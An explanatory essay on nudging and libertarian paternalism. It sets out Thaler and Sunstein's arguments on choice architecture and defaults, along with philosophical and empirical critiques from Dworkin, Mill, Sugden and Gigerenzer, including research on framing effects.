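# Nudges and paternalism: does human irrationality justify experts steering people's choices?

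## What nudges are and what counts as paternalism

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts what people choose while leaving every option open. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They argue that because people make predictable mistakes and every choice has to be presented somehow, governments and employers may present choices in ways that lead people towards what is good for them. They call this position libertarian paternalism. Paternalism in general means influencing or overriding people's choices for their own good, and many philosophers and economists distrust it.

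Governments took up nudging quickly. The first behavioural science teams appeared around 2010, and their number has grown steadily since (OECD 2024). Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, created by David Cameron's government, was among the earliest. In the United States, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, and a presidential order of that period directed agencies to consider warnings, disclosure and suitable default rules. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) report in *The Value of Behavioral Policies* that governments in more than 200 jurisdictions have set up behavioural units. The world has fewer than 200 countries, so that figure must include cities and provinces, or count units rather than jurisdictions. The OECD has mapped over 300 institutions in 63 countries, more than 200 of them within the governments of 56 countries.

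### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the setting in which people make a choice, including the order of the options, the wording, and what happens if they do nothing. On a supermarket shelf, for example, some brands have to be at eye level and others near the floor. Anyone who designs such a setting, whether a government, an employer or a shop, is a choice architect, and may well not realize it.

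In 2008, Thaler and Sunstein defined a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in ..." without forbidding any option or changing people's financial incentives by much. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges influence "Humans", their word for ordinary people, while "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks, would ignore them.

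In *A review of nudges*, Congiu and Moscati (2022) find problems with each condition of the 2008 definition. Their best example is a five-cent tax on disposable shopping bags, which cut demand for the bags by almost half, whereas a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had no significant effect. An Econ would see the same small price difference in both. Shoppers evidently minded losing five cents more than they liked gaining five, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. The tax therefore works partly as a price, which an Econ would take into account, and partly through loss aversion, which an Econ lacks, so it is unclear whether it counts as a nudge under the 2008 definition.

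Later writers have used both a narrow and a broad definition of nudges. The philosopher Pelle Hansen defines them narrowly, as interventions that work by making use of people's biases, habits and mental limits. Sunstein includes any initiative that steers people while letting them go their own way. A GPS device is a nudge under Sunstein's definition but hardly one under Hansen's, because it gives drivers information that even a perfectly rational driver would want. Much of the dispute over nudging comes from this difference. Critics who call nudges manipulative usually have the narrow kind in mind, while Sunstein tends to reply with examples such as GPS devices, warning labels and reminders.

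The most common nudge is the default, the outcome that applies to a person who makes no choice. A default need not favour that person. For example, some magazine subscriptions renew each year unless the reader cancels, and publishers know that many readers never get round to cancelling.

Sunstein (2026), in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, divides nudges into educative and architectural ones. Educative nudges inform or remind people, as an allergy label on food or a text message about tomorrow's doctor's appointment does. Architectural nudges change how a choice is set up, as when a school automatically enrols children in free lunches and lets parents withdraw them. Automatic enrolment can be so effective, and attracts most of the objections, because it works on people who do nothing, whereas an educative nudge works only if somebody reads it and acts.

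### Paternalism and Mill's harm principle

Philosophers have usually defined paternalism more strictly than Thaler and Sunstein do. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the one who interferes does so only because they believe it will do the person good. Motorcycle helmet laws are a standard example. A warning on a cigarette packet would not count, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty.

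Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, drop interference from the definition of paternalism. They call a policy paternalistic if somebody selects it with the aim of influencing people's choices so as to make those people better off. Dworkin remarks that replacing "paternalism" with "benevolence" here would lose nothing important, and he has a point. Accepting libertarian paternalism therefore does not commit a reader to helmet laws, and good arguments against helmet laws do not by themselves refute the case for arranging a cafeteria to encourage healthier choices. In the debate over nudges, "paternalism" has this wide sense, and bans and mandates that protect people from their own choices are called "coercive paternalism."

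John Stuart Mill made the classic case against interfering with people for their own good in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use power over an adult against that adult's will only to prevent harm to others, which is known as the harm principle. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill limited the principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. He also accepted reasoning with people, pleading with them and trying to persuade them, as long as no one compelled them or punished them for going their own way.

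A default does not fit neatly into this scheme. It compels nobody, so Mill's prohibition does not obviously apply to it, but it does not persuade either, since it gives the person no reason to do anything. *On Liberty* does not settle whether to treat a default more like pleading or more like compulsion, and both sides have claimed Mill's support.

According to Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the argument Mill emphasized most for his rule was that ordinary people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than any outsider can, and that officials who overrule them rely on general presumptions that may be false, or true in general but wrong for the case at hand. This argument weakens if psychologists can show that people often misjudge what will serve them. Such findings would not weaken Mill's other reason, which was that a person's own way of arranging their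 life is best because it is their own.

Defenders of paternalism often narrow their claim by distinguishing a person's ends from the means the person chooses to reach them. In Dworkin's example, requiring a seatbelt serves the ends of a driver who values safety over convenience. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who truly prefers feeling the wind to being safer replaces the rider's end with somebody else's. Dworkin calls the first kind of interference weak paternalism and the second strong paternalism. Sunstein calls them means paternalism and ends paternalism, and he compares means paternalism to a GPS, which suggests a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

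How forcefully a policy steers people is separate from whose goals it serves. Means paternalism can be forceful. Sunstein counts a ban on trans fats as an example, provided that the ban fits what eaters themselves want from their food. A gentle nudge could also steer people towards an end they do not share, as when a default favours a longer life for patients who care more about other things.

Sunstein (2013) admits in *The Storrs Lectures* that the line between means and ends is also less firm than the seatbelt example suggests. When a person smokes today and regrets it tomorrow, their end could be the pleasure of the cigarette or a healthy old age. If we describe ends broadly enough ("that my life go well"), every intervention becomes a matter of means, but if we describe them narrowly enough ("to smoke this now"), every intervention overrides an end. For such cases, Sunstein proposes asking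 about the person's welfare over time instead. That may be sensible, but it gives up some of what made means paternalism attractive, because someone else must then weigh the smoker's present welfare against their future welfare.

### The standard of rationality and the departures from it

We can only call a choice a mistake if we have a standard of correct choice, and in this debate that standard comes from economics. Congiu and Moscati explain that until late in the twentieth century, most economic models assumed that people have stable and mutually consistent preferences, handle information correctly, and choose the available option they rank highest. The experiments mainly test three requirements of this standard.

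Rational preferences must be consistent. If a journal sells an online subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125, adding a print-only subscription for $125 should not change anyone's choice between the first two, since the combined subscription offers more for the same price. In experiments, however, more people choose the combined subscription when the print-only offer is included.

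Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how far new evidence should move an earlier estimate. In its simplest form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a description is four times as likely to be true of an engineer as of a lawyer, and the person described was drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that this person is an engineer are 30 × 4 to 70 × 1, or 120 to 70, a probability of about 63 per cent. If the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the same description should give odds of 280 to 30, a probability of about 90 per cent.

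A rational person also makes the same choice when the same facts are described in different words. Theorists call this requirement description invariance.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a research programme on testing whether people meet such requirements. They wrote short problems for which logic or probability theory dictates an answer, or at least dictates that two versions must receive the same answer, and observed how people responded. In the problem about engineers and lawyers, they gave participants a personality sketch that fitted the stereotype of an engineer. Participants' estimates of the probability that the person was an engineer were much the same whether the group held mostly engineers or mostly lawyers. To test the effect of wording, Kahneman and Tversky described an imaginary disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, programme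 A saves 200 people, and programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Most participants chose A. In the other version, 400 people die under programme C, and programme D has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Most participants chose D, although C has the same outcome as A, and D has the same odds as B.

Kahneman and Tversky were interested in these errors because they tended in the same direction, whereas random errors would cancel out across a large group. They attributed the errors to heuristics, simple rules of thumb that use only part of the available information. A person uses a heuristic when they judge the sketch by how closely it resembles a typical engineer and disregard how many engineers there are. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of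 rationality, and here the bias is the neglect of the group's make-up. The same answer may not be an error under a different standard, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes the usual reading of both experiments on grounds of that kind.

Thaler and Sunstein drew on this work to describe how ordinary people choose. In 2003 they wrote that people make forecasts that break Bayes' rule, use heuristics that lead to blunders, reverse their preferences, and choose differently when the wording changes. They added that people have trouble with self-control in the form of present bias, the tendency to give more weight to what happens now than to what happens later.

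### Where the dispute lies

People who argue about nudging are often arguing about different things. One is the technique itself, which is much older than its name. Engineers painted stripes across Chicago highways to make drivers slow down, an airport etched a fly in its urinals to improve men's aim, and online shops let customers order with one click. Gigerenzer, who is among the severest critics of Thaler and Sunstein, says in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) that he does not object to nudging as such.

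Many nudges are meant to benefit someone other than the person nudged. Tax offices, for example, tell late payers that most of their peers pay on time. In an interview that the World Economic Forum published in 2021, Sunstein described Swiss households that are enrolled in clean-energy programmes unless they opt out, and said that the aim is to cut emissions and not necessarily to help the households. Defaults that presume consent to organ donation are meant to help patients waiting for a transplant. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, suggested calling this "libertarian benevolence". Such nudges still need a defence, and one may object that they work by stealth, but they are not paternalistic. Some nudges benefit both the person nudged and others. A shop that steers customers towards an efficient refrigerator may lower both their bills and their emissions,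 and the evidence one should ask for depends on which of the two justifies the steering.

Libertarian paternalism is a justification only for nudges meant to make people better off, "as judged by themselves" in the words of the 2008 book *Nudge*. It is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalistic because private and public institutions try to influence them for their own good. The dispute is about this justification, so someone could reject it and still send appointment reminders, or accept it and still think a particular default is foolish.

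The central argument moves from the finding that people err predictably to the conclusion that experts may steer them. In his 2013 lectures, Sunstein argues that when human error leads people to harm their own interests, government has good, though rebuttable, grounds to act even if nobody else suffers, and that it should usually do so by nudging because people differ and officials make mistakes. The philosopher Sarah Conly starts from much the same findings but concludes in favour of bans. Gigerenzer doubts the findings and points out that the argument also requires people to be nearly incapable of learning better, since otherwise one could simply teach them. It further requires that people who break rules of probability in experiments also tend to choose badly in life, that experts can tell what the people they steer would want and are willing to steer them there, and that treating adults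 this way is acceptable.

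## Sunstein and Thaler's case for steering choices without closing them off

In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler argued for libertarian paternalism in a law review article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, aimed largely at lawyers and economists who opposed all paternalism. They traced this opposition to a false assumption and two misconceptions. The false assumption is that almost all people, almost all of the time, choose what is best for them, or at least choose better than anyone else could for them. The misconceptions are that planners can avoid paternalism and that paternalism always involves coercion. Sunstein and Thaler thought that even a committed libertarian who gave up these beliefs could let a planner steer people towards their own good, as long as anyone could easily choose differently.

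### Whether people choose best for themselves

The assumption that people choose what is best for them is true by definition, and uninformative, if "best" just means whatever they choose. If it is a factual claim, Sunstein and Thaler thought it obviously false. A chess novice loses to an expert by making bad moves, and a few hints would improve those moves. How well people choose also depends on the subject. Most adults have eaten enough ice cream to know which flavours they like, but they seldom choose a medical treatment or an investment and find it hard to predict the results. Sunstein and Thaler also noted that more than 60 per cent of Americans were overweight or obese when they wrote. They thought it absurd to suppose that everyone was choosing the best diet for themselves, even allowing that people care about taste as well as health.

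Chess is a misleadingly easy example. The novice and the adviser both want the novice to win, and the rules settle who has won, but no rules settle how much pleasure a person should give up for health. Evidence of error also refutes only half of the assumption, since someone can admit that people make many mistakes and still believe that they choose better for themselves than officials would choose for them. Sunstein and Thaler concede that their findings do not show that third parties can usually do better. They conclude only that some policy might improve on what people now choose.

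A study of retirement savers comes closer to supporting the argument, because the savers themselves judged the portfolios. Benartzi and Thaler (2002), in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?*, asked what employees gained from picking their own investments. Using employees' latest account statements, the researchers showed each of them the range of retirement incomes to expect from three portfolios, labelled only A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. On average, employees rated the average portfolio as highly as their own and the median portfolio significantly higher. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

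This result doesn't depend on anyone else's values, so it is better evidence than the figures on obesity. But the portfolio that employees liked was the midpoint of what their colleagues had freely chosen, not an expert's design, so a planner who wanted to copy it would first need many people to choose for themselves. The study also doesn't establish what went wrong with the employees' own choices. CFA Institute's *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?* (2003), a summary for investment professionals, suggests that participants may know too little about investments or about their own preferences. If they know too little about investments, the charts helped by turning a list of funds into a retirement income, and the obvious remedy is to show people such charts when they choose. If they don't know their own preferences, it is unclear why we should trust their quick rating of three charts more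 than the choice they made with their own savings.

### The cafeteria director

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example concerns the misconception that planners can avoid paternalism. The director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Something has to come early, and Sunstein and Thaler give her four strategies:

1. Feature the items that she thinks would leave customers best off, all things considered.
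2. Feature items at random.
3. Feature the items that she thinks would make customers as obese as possible.
4. Give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Nobody would recommend that a cafeteria director arrange the food to make customers obese, and Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend a random order. The director also can't follow an antipaternalist's advice to give customers what they would choose on their own, because customers always choose from food in some order, and their choices change with the order. Where the arrangement has a large effect, Sunstein and Thaler say, customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They limit this claim to a range of reasonable options, since no position in the line would sell much hot asparagus pie and no default would persuade workers to save 99 per cent of their pay.

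To show that preferences can be missing in this way, they describe a study in which Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people how much they would pay to make road travel safer. The researchers first showed some people a figure of £25 and others £75, then moved the figure up and down to find the least and the most that each would pay. For a reduction of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, the maximum was £149 in the £25 group and the minimum was £232 in the £75 group. Because the two ranges did not overlap, it is hard to believe that people had a value in mind before the researchers asked.

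Defaults and orderings can sway people who already have a clear preference, as another of Sunstein and Thaler's examples shows. When American tax law changed so that employees could pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago switched everyone to the new arrangement unless they objected. Any employee would rather pay less tax, yet Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if the university had asked people to return a form, many professors, probably including themselves, would not have done so. They list several reasons why defaults work, including inertia, the belief that a default is a recommendation, and ill-formed preferences, and then remark that the choice among these explanations "does not greatly matter". That is true for showing that defaults have effects, but the choice matters a good deal for justifying them, because a planner can serve a preference that inertia keeps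 people from acting on but cannot serve one that does not exist.

### Requiring everyone to choose

An employer could avoid setting a default for its pension plan by making every employee tick "in" or "out". Sunstein and Thaler call this coerced choosing, and reply that many employees would rather not have to decide. An employer who makes them decide anyway is being paternalistic too, by assuming that choosing is good for people whether or not they agree. Requiring a choice also influences the outcome, as any other design does. In the plans Sunstein and Thaler discuss, it produced more savers than an opt-in form and fewer than automatic enrolment.

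In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein now replies that people exercise agency both in making choices and in deciding whether to make them. If someone prefers not to choose, he says, we should be inclined to respect that preference, "not because we are paternalistic but because we are not paternalistic."

This is a fair objection to forcing a decision on people who have asked to be spared it. It is weaker support for a default, because planners rarely ask people whether they want to decide, and someone who leaves a form in a drawer hasn't necessarily chosen to let planners decide. Even people who want someone else to decide may care who it is, just as a diner may happily take the waiter's advice without wanting the restaurant's owner to pick the most profitable dish. Sunstein and Thaler do recommend requiring a choice when planners are unsure what would be good for people. If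 the form is short and the decision important, finding out seems worth a minute's annoyance.

### Opting out

Sunstein and Thaler also use the cafeteria to argue that paternalism need not be coercive. A director who puts fruit before the desserts forces nobody to eat fruit. They allow, however, that coercion comes in degrees. The director could move the desserts elsewhere, so that diners have to get up after the meal to fetch one, and some diners would welcome the obstacle. At the far end of the scale, a seat belt law with a large fine is coercive, but it becomes less so as the fine approaches zero. How libertarian a policy is therefore depends on how hard it is to refuse, and Sunstein and Thaler accept some policies that impose a noticeable burden. For example, they classify as libertarian paternalism an American law that lets departing employees sign away their right to sue for age discrimination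 only if the employer has given them at least 21 days to think about it and advised them in writing to consult a lawyer.

Sunstein and Thaler also use the right to opt out to answer people who distrust planners. They admit that officials make mistakes and face pressure from interest groups, and they regard the opt-out as a safeguard because it lets people reject a plan that is confused or badly motivated. To those who would ban bad choices, they reply that planners have limits too, like the people they would overrule, and that in many settings the freedom to opt out is too valuable to lose.

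Defaults work because people do not opt out, so the same inertia that makes a good default effective also keeps a bad one in place. The right to opt out protects people when a plan is bad enough to notice. Workers would object to losing most of their pay, but they may put up with a slightly bad plan for years. Sunstein and Thaler concede, for example, that some workers whom an employer enrols at a savings rate of 3 per cent would have saved more if left alone. They also treat a low opt-out rate as some evidence, though not proof, that people like where they have ended up. That inference is reasonable for people who have looked at their position, but much weaker for people who have never thought about it.

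### "As judged by themselves"

The own-lights standard comes from the phrase "as judged by themselves" in *Nudge*. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that he and Thaler meant the phrase to limit what a paternalist may do, not to defend against the charge of paternalism, which they accept.

The standard is clearest when a person already wants something and the nudge helps them get it. Luke, one of Sunstein's invented characters, has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, so his doctor texts him. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Both would welcome the nudge beforehand and are glad of it afterward.

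Mary is a harder case. A default puts her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had put her in an expensive plan with fuller coverage, she would have liked that just as much, so both defaults pass the own-lights standard. Sunstein accepts that in such cases the standard can only rule out plans Mary would dislike, and that a planner who has to pick a default must study her welfare directly or find out what well-informed people actively choose.

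If approval afterwards is enough, planners who are good at changing minds can meet the standard most easily. Sunstein recognizes this danger and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* extends this worry, arguing that the social environment shapes what people want as well as what they choose. A government that offers to help people satisfy their preferences may therefore have helped shape those preferences.

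In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* is persuasive partly because it switches between two readings of the clause in his title. On one reading, the clause concerns people like Ted, who admit to a lack of self-control. On the other, it concerns hidden preferences that people would act on if they made no errors. Sugden doubts that many people admit to problems of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some such problem. But Sunstein's question encouraged them to agree, because it began by telling them that many people believe they have one, "whether large or small", and gave examples. Admitting to an occasional lack of willpower also doesn't mean wanting the government's help with it.

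In 2020 Sunstein restated the standard as a presumption in favour of people's "informed and behaviorally unbiased judgments". This deals with the person who is happy with a bad plan out of ignorance, but it means somebody else has to work out what Mary would say if she had full information and no biases. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that such "purified" preferences are inconsistent with the finding of behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives, a finding the cafeteria argument relies on. Sunstein and Thaler can say that preferences are often missing, or that planners should serve the preferences people would have without their errors, but not both about the same choice.

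### Behavioural market failures and miswanting

Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to a market failure, such as a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours without the damage being reflected in the price of its goods. In his Storrs lectures, Sunstein added "behavioral market failures", in which people's errors lead them to harm themselves. These errors can come from present bias or from inattention to costs that sellers do not make prominent, such as overdraft fees. In one study, people who had answered a survey about these fees were less likely to incur one in the following month. People are also too optimistic. Smokers who know the risks of smoking, for example, still think their own risk is lower than the average smoker's. People also judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

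Markets correct some of these errors, since companies sell programmes and apps that help people control themselves. But competition can also reward companies for exploiting mistakes, because a lender that refuses to profit from its customers' confusion may lose out to competitors that exploit it.

In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler defended steering largely on the ground that planners, like whoever arranges the food in a cafeteria, influence people whatever they do. In the lectures, Sunstein argued that a behavioural market failure is a reason to act even where government could choose not to, unless acting would do more harm than the failure itself.

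The new argument also requires more evidence. Sunstein discusses American fuel-economy rules, where most of the estimated benefits come from drivers' savings on fuel. On the usual economic view, buyers have already weighed those savings, so a regulator who counts them must show that buyers overlook them. Some buyers may know the figures and prefer a faster car.

Sunstein's recent writing applies the same idea to prices. Economists commonly measure how much a person values something by willingness to pay, the most the person would give for it. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, calls this measure generally reasonable and says it respects people's autonomy because it does not make them buy things they think aren't worth having. According to the description that Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026) reprints, his book *The Price of Happiness* argues that people often "miswant": they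 buy goods that do not make them happy and refuse goods that would improve their lives. This happens when they lack information or suffer from biases, but when buyers know what they are getting, their willingness to pay deserves respect.

Some regretted choices, however, are not cases of miswanting. Sunstein (2026) reports in the *World Happiness Report* that many people who use a social media platform wish it did not exist and would pay to get rid of it. A person may sensibly stay because all their friends are there, while wishing that everybody would leave. A reminder or a default aimed at one user at a time would not help that person.

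In the abstract of *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) now says that libertarian paternalism often has the advantage over coercion when people differ, that the case for coercion grows stronger when all or most of them err, and that antipaternalism makes a great deal of sense when people differ and are also well informed and free from bias. This conditional position is very different from the claim that nobody can avoid paternalism, and it is easier to defend. It also means that settling a particular proposal requires knowing what share of the people affected are making a mistake.

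### Whether steering is unavoidable

Sunstein has not given up the inevitability argument, though. In Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he wrote that nudges and choice architecture are inevitable and that wishing them away is pointless. He has since repeated the point, using the example that every website has a design. In an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, he adds that the weather, customs and spontaneous orders nudge people too.

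Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make paternalism unavoidable. By Sunstein and Thaler's definition, paternalism must aim to make people better off, and a cafeteria director who arranges the dishes alphabetically influences her customers without that aim. When Sunstein and Thaler call paternalism inevitable, they use the word more loosely, for any intervention that "affects what people choose". The weather also affects what people choose without being paternalistic, and its influence doesn't give officials permission to steer people for their own good.

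In the Storrs lectures, Sunstein came close to granting this. He allowed that officials might avoid paternalism in the strict sense even though they cannot avoid all effects on choices, and he agreed that a government can do without warnings and educational campaigns. The inevitability argument covers only features a setting must have, such as an order for the options or a rule for people who do nothing. It does not cover putting graphic pictures on cigarette packets or removing the desserts. It also does not show that someone who has to exert some influence may exert as much as possible.

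A more modest argument survives. If the director has to pick an order and can foresee its effects, customers' welfare seems a better reason for picking one than most others. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* argues that because choice architects cannot help contributing to what people choose, they may consider which choices they are contributing to, and that doing so need not objectionably substitute their judgement for anyone else's. The legal scholar Pierre Schlag, who is sceptical of libertarian paternalism as an ideology, found the basic idea "really hard to fault" as advice on delivering services. But in *Nudge, Choice Architecture, and Libertarian Paternalism* (2010), he observed that it works less well in disputes about rights or about who should get what, because calling something a matter of choice architecture assumes those questions are already answered. Whether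 the argument succeeds in a given case depends on how good the alternatives are.

Critics sometimes ask for a neutral arrangement. Sunstein answers that no arrangement is entirely neutral in its effects, which is right wherever order or wording matters. But a planner can still aim to be neutral and can reduce the effects, for example by dropping a default and asking people to choose. Sunstein accepts that this would be wise if officials were overwhelmingly likely to err or had bad motives, but he does not think American experience with nudges supports such a gloomy view of them.

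Sunstein and Thaler dismiss random arrangement too quickly. It is a poor way to arrange food in a cafeteria, but it is the right way to order names on a ballot paper, because voters favour names near the top. The official who lays out the ballot should randomise the order even if she is sure which candidate would govern best, because it is not her place to influence the vote. The same applies wherever the designer has no right to favour an option, and a critic of nudging can argue that such cases are more common than Sunstein and Thaler suppose.

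Others would leave the arrangement to the market, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food will lose its customers, and people can leave a cafeteria more easily than a government. Sunstein and Thaler reply that competition leaves a cafeteria's director a good deal of discretion, and that markets themselves start from legal rules. If an employment contract does not mention dismissal, the law has to determine whether the employer may dismiss at will or only for good cause. Their best evidence comes from car insurance. In New Jersey, the default was a cheaper policy without the full right to sue, and about 20 per cent of drivers paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania, the default included the full right, and 75 per cent of drivers kept it even though they could give it up for a lower premium. A legislature cannot leave the choice of default to the market, because the market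 starts from the default. It could still choose one for its simplicity, or because most people would agree to it, without any view about what is good for drivers.

The remaining proposal is to give people all the facts. Sunstein and Thaler call this "hopelessly inadequate" because facts have to be presented in some way. Patients are much more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 per cent are dead, and the wording affects doctors too. Some frightening but accurate health messages backfire because people cope with the fear by not thinking about the danger. Informing people therefore takes skill, but a doctor can still inform patients without steering them by giving both figures and letting them decide.

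### People who are rational but busy

Sunstein also denies that the case for nudging requires people to be irrational. The abstract of one of his papers, posted on The Living Library as *Misconceptions about Nudges*, lists that idea as a misconception. A GPS helps a rational driver who does not know the roads, and a reminder helps anyone with a lot to remember. Sunstein also imagines a cafeteria customer who makes no errors but takes the first item she sees because she is busy and deciding isn't worth her time, so the order of the dishes affects her as much as anyone. In the Storrs lectures, he points out that none of us decides where to put stop signs or how to test food for disease, and that we would soon be overwhelmed if we had to.

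Many nudges, especially educative ones, can therefore be defended even if the experiments on human error are in doubt. But nudging does less good if people aren't making mistakes. If the busy customer is right that her lunch isn't worth much thought, then by her own judgment little depends on it, and a director who improves it does her only a small favour. When the stakes are large, Sunstein and Thaler find it hard to explain as purely rational behaviour why so many people keep a default they could change with trivial effort. So their argument again relies on mistakes in the cases where steering could do the most good.

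Some of these cases still have one possible rational explanation. A worker may take a pension plan's default as a recommendation, assuming that somebody informed has thought about it. That is a sensible way to save time only if the designer is competent and has the worker's interests in mind, and the worker may well extend the same trust to a magazine subscription that renews automatically.

If people didn't make errors, government in particular would also have less to do. A rational driver who wants directions can buy a GPS. Sellers may hide unwelcome facts about their products, but that is an ordinary market failure, which justifies compulsory labels even if buyers have no biases. If citizens were all rational but busy, then apart from requiring such labels, government would mainly need to design good forms, websites and legal defaults, which it has to provide anyway.

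## The objection that people are less irrational than nudging assumes

For Sunstein and Thaler, steering people can do much good only if people make mistakes. Critics often complain that this treats a person as little more than a set of biases. Gigerenzer similarly objects that libertarian paternalists want to protect us "from our systematic reasoning errors, inertia, and intuition", as if the enemy were inside our heads.

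Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reduces the case for nudging to three assumptions and the conclusion that governments should nudge. The assumptions are that people's intuitions are systematically biased; that these biases persist like visual illusions, so education hardly helps; and that they reduce people's wealth, health or happiness. The third is needed because harmless errors would not call for intervention.

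Like Hansen, he defines nudging narrowly, as steering that exploits people's biases, so his criticism applies mainly to defaults and the wording of choices.

### A different standard of rationality

Kahneman and Tversky found that people depart from logic and probability theory and put the fault in people, but Gigerenzer argues that the standard is often at fault. He proposes ecological rationality, on which a way of deciding is rational if it does well in the environment where people use it. He took the idea from Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because studying one blade can't explain how scissors cut. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have since proposed an even wider standard, which they call inclusive rationality.

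In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer argues that the economists' standard suits only some situations. A roulette player can know every outcome and its probability, and so can calculate the expected loss, but a company launching a new product knows neither the full set of outcomes nor their probabilities. In chess the rules are clear, but no person or computer can work out the best move. Leonard Savage, who wrote the axioms of modern expected utility theory, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to cases like the last two. If Savage was right, ignoring the theory when starting a business is not in itself a mistake.

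The ecological standard is sensible but easy to abuse. Almost any habit does well in some environment, so anyone who defends a habit this way has to say which environment they mean and what counts as doing well. Gigerenzer tries to do this for three of the errors on Thaler and Sunstein's list: sensitivity to wording, neglect of Bayes' rule, and reliance on heuristics.

### What the wording tells the listener

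Thaler and Sunstein wrote that framing works because people "tend to be somewhat mindless, passive decision makers." Gigerenzer disputes this, citing an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie. They put a full glass and an empty one on a table, asked participants to pour half the water into the empty one, and then asked them to move the "half-empty" glass to the table's edge. Most people moved the glass that had started full. Both glasses now held the same amount, but participants could tell from the phrase which one the experimenter probably meant.

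He analyses the surgery example in the same way. A patient considering a heart operation needs to know whether people live longer with it than without it. The patient can't learn this from either "90 per cent are alive after five years" or "10 per cent are dead", so they look for other clues, including the doctor's choice of words. McKenzie and Nelson found that when fewer patients would survive without the treatment, 80 to 94 per cent of speakers described it by its survival rate. When more would survive without it, speakers chose that description less often. The choice of frame therefore conveys a recommendation, and it is reasonable for the patient to take it into account.

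But the information that a doctor's wording reveals helps the patient only if the doctor is candid. A hospital that earns money from operations can describe all of them by their survival rates, and patients who take this wording as a recommendation, which is usually a sensible inference, will be misled. People can therefore be steered even when they reason well.

Gigerenzer's other point about surgery is a stronger objection to the textbook lesson. Moxey and colleagues reviewed 40 framing studies, mostly of hypothetical choices. The survival wording made people more willing to accept surgery, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had this effect for medication or immunisation, or when the decisions were real. Sunstein and Thaler rely on the surgery example to argue that nobody can inform patients without influencing them.

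The dispute over the disease problem has gone further because researchers have been able to test the rival explanations. In the original experiment, according to *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, about 72 per cent chose the sure programme when the outcomes were worded as lives saved, and about 78 per cent chose the gamble when they were worded as deaths. Gigerenzer noticed that Kahneman and Tversky had described the gamble completely but the sure programme only in part. Participants read that 200 people would be saved, but not what would happen to the other 400.

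Some participants apparently took "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 would be saved. The gamble saves 600 × 1/3 = 200 people on average, so on that reading the sure programme is better. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die, which makes the gamble better. On these readings, choosing the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other is not an error. Anton Kühberger, David Mandel and others tested this by completing the description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), and in their experiments the framing effect disappeared. Gigerenzer concluded in 2018 that the missing information caused the whole effect.

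More recent experiments show that mismatched descriptions cause only part of the framing effect. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether the descriptions of the sure option and the gamble each gave the good outcome, the bad outcome or both. This makes nine combinations when the problem is about gains and nine when it is about losses. Pairing each gain combination with each loss combination gave 81 versions of the framing effect, which DeKay and Dou studied in samples of 906 and 521 people. Depending on what the descriptions include, the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse.

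In a follow-up, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the work with a larger sample. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as successful. The 1,697 participants closely resembled the American population in census data, and 477 of them chose between completely described options, many more than before. As the title indicates, the wording still affected choices. A defender of Gigerenzer could say that "saved" and "die" carry a hint even when all the numbers are given. That may be true, but completing the description was supposed to separate intelligent inference from error.

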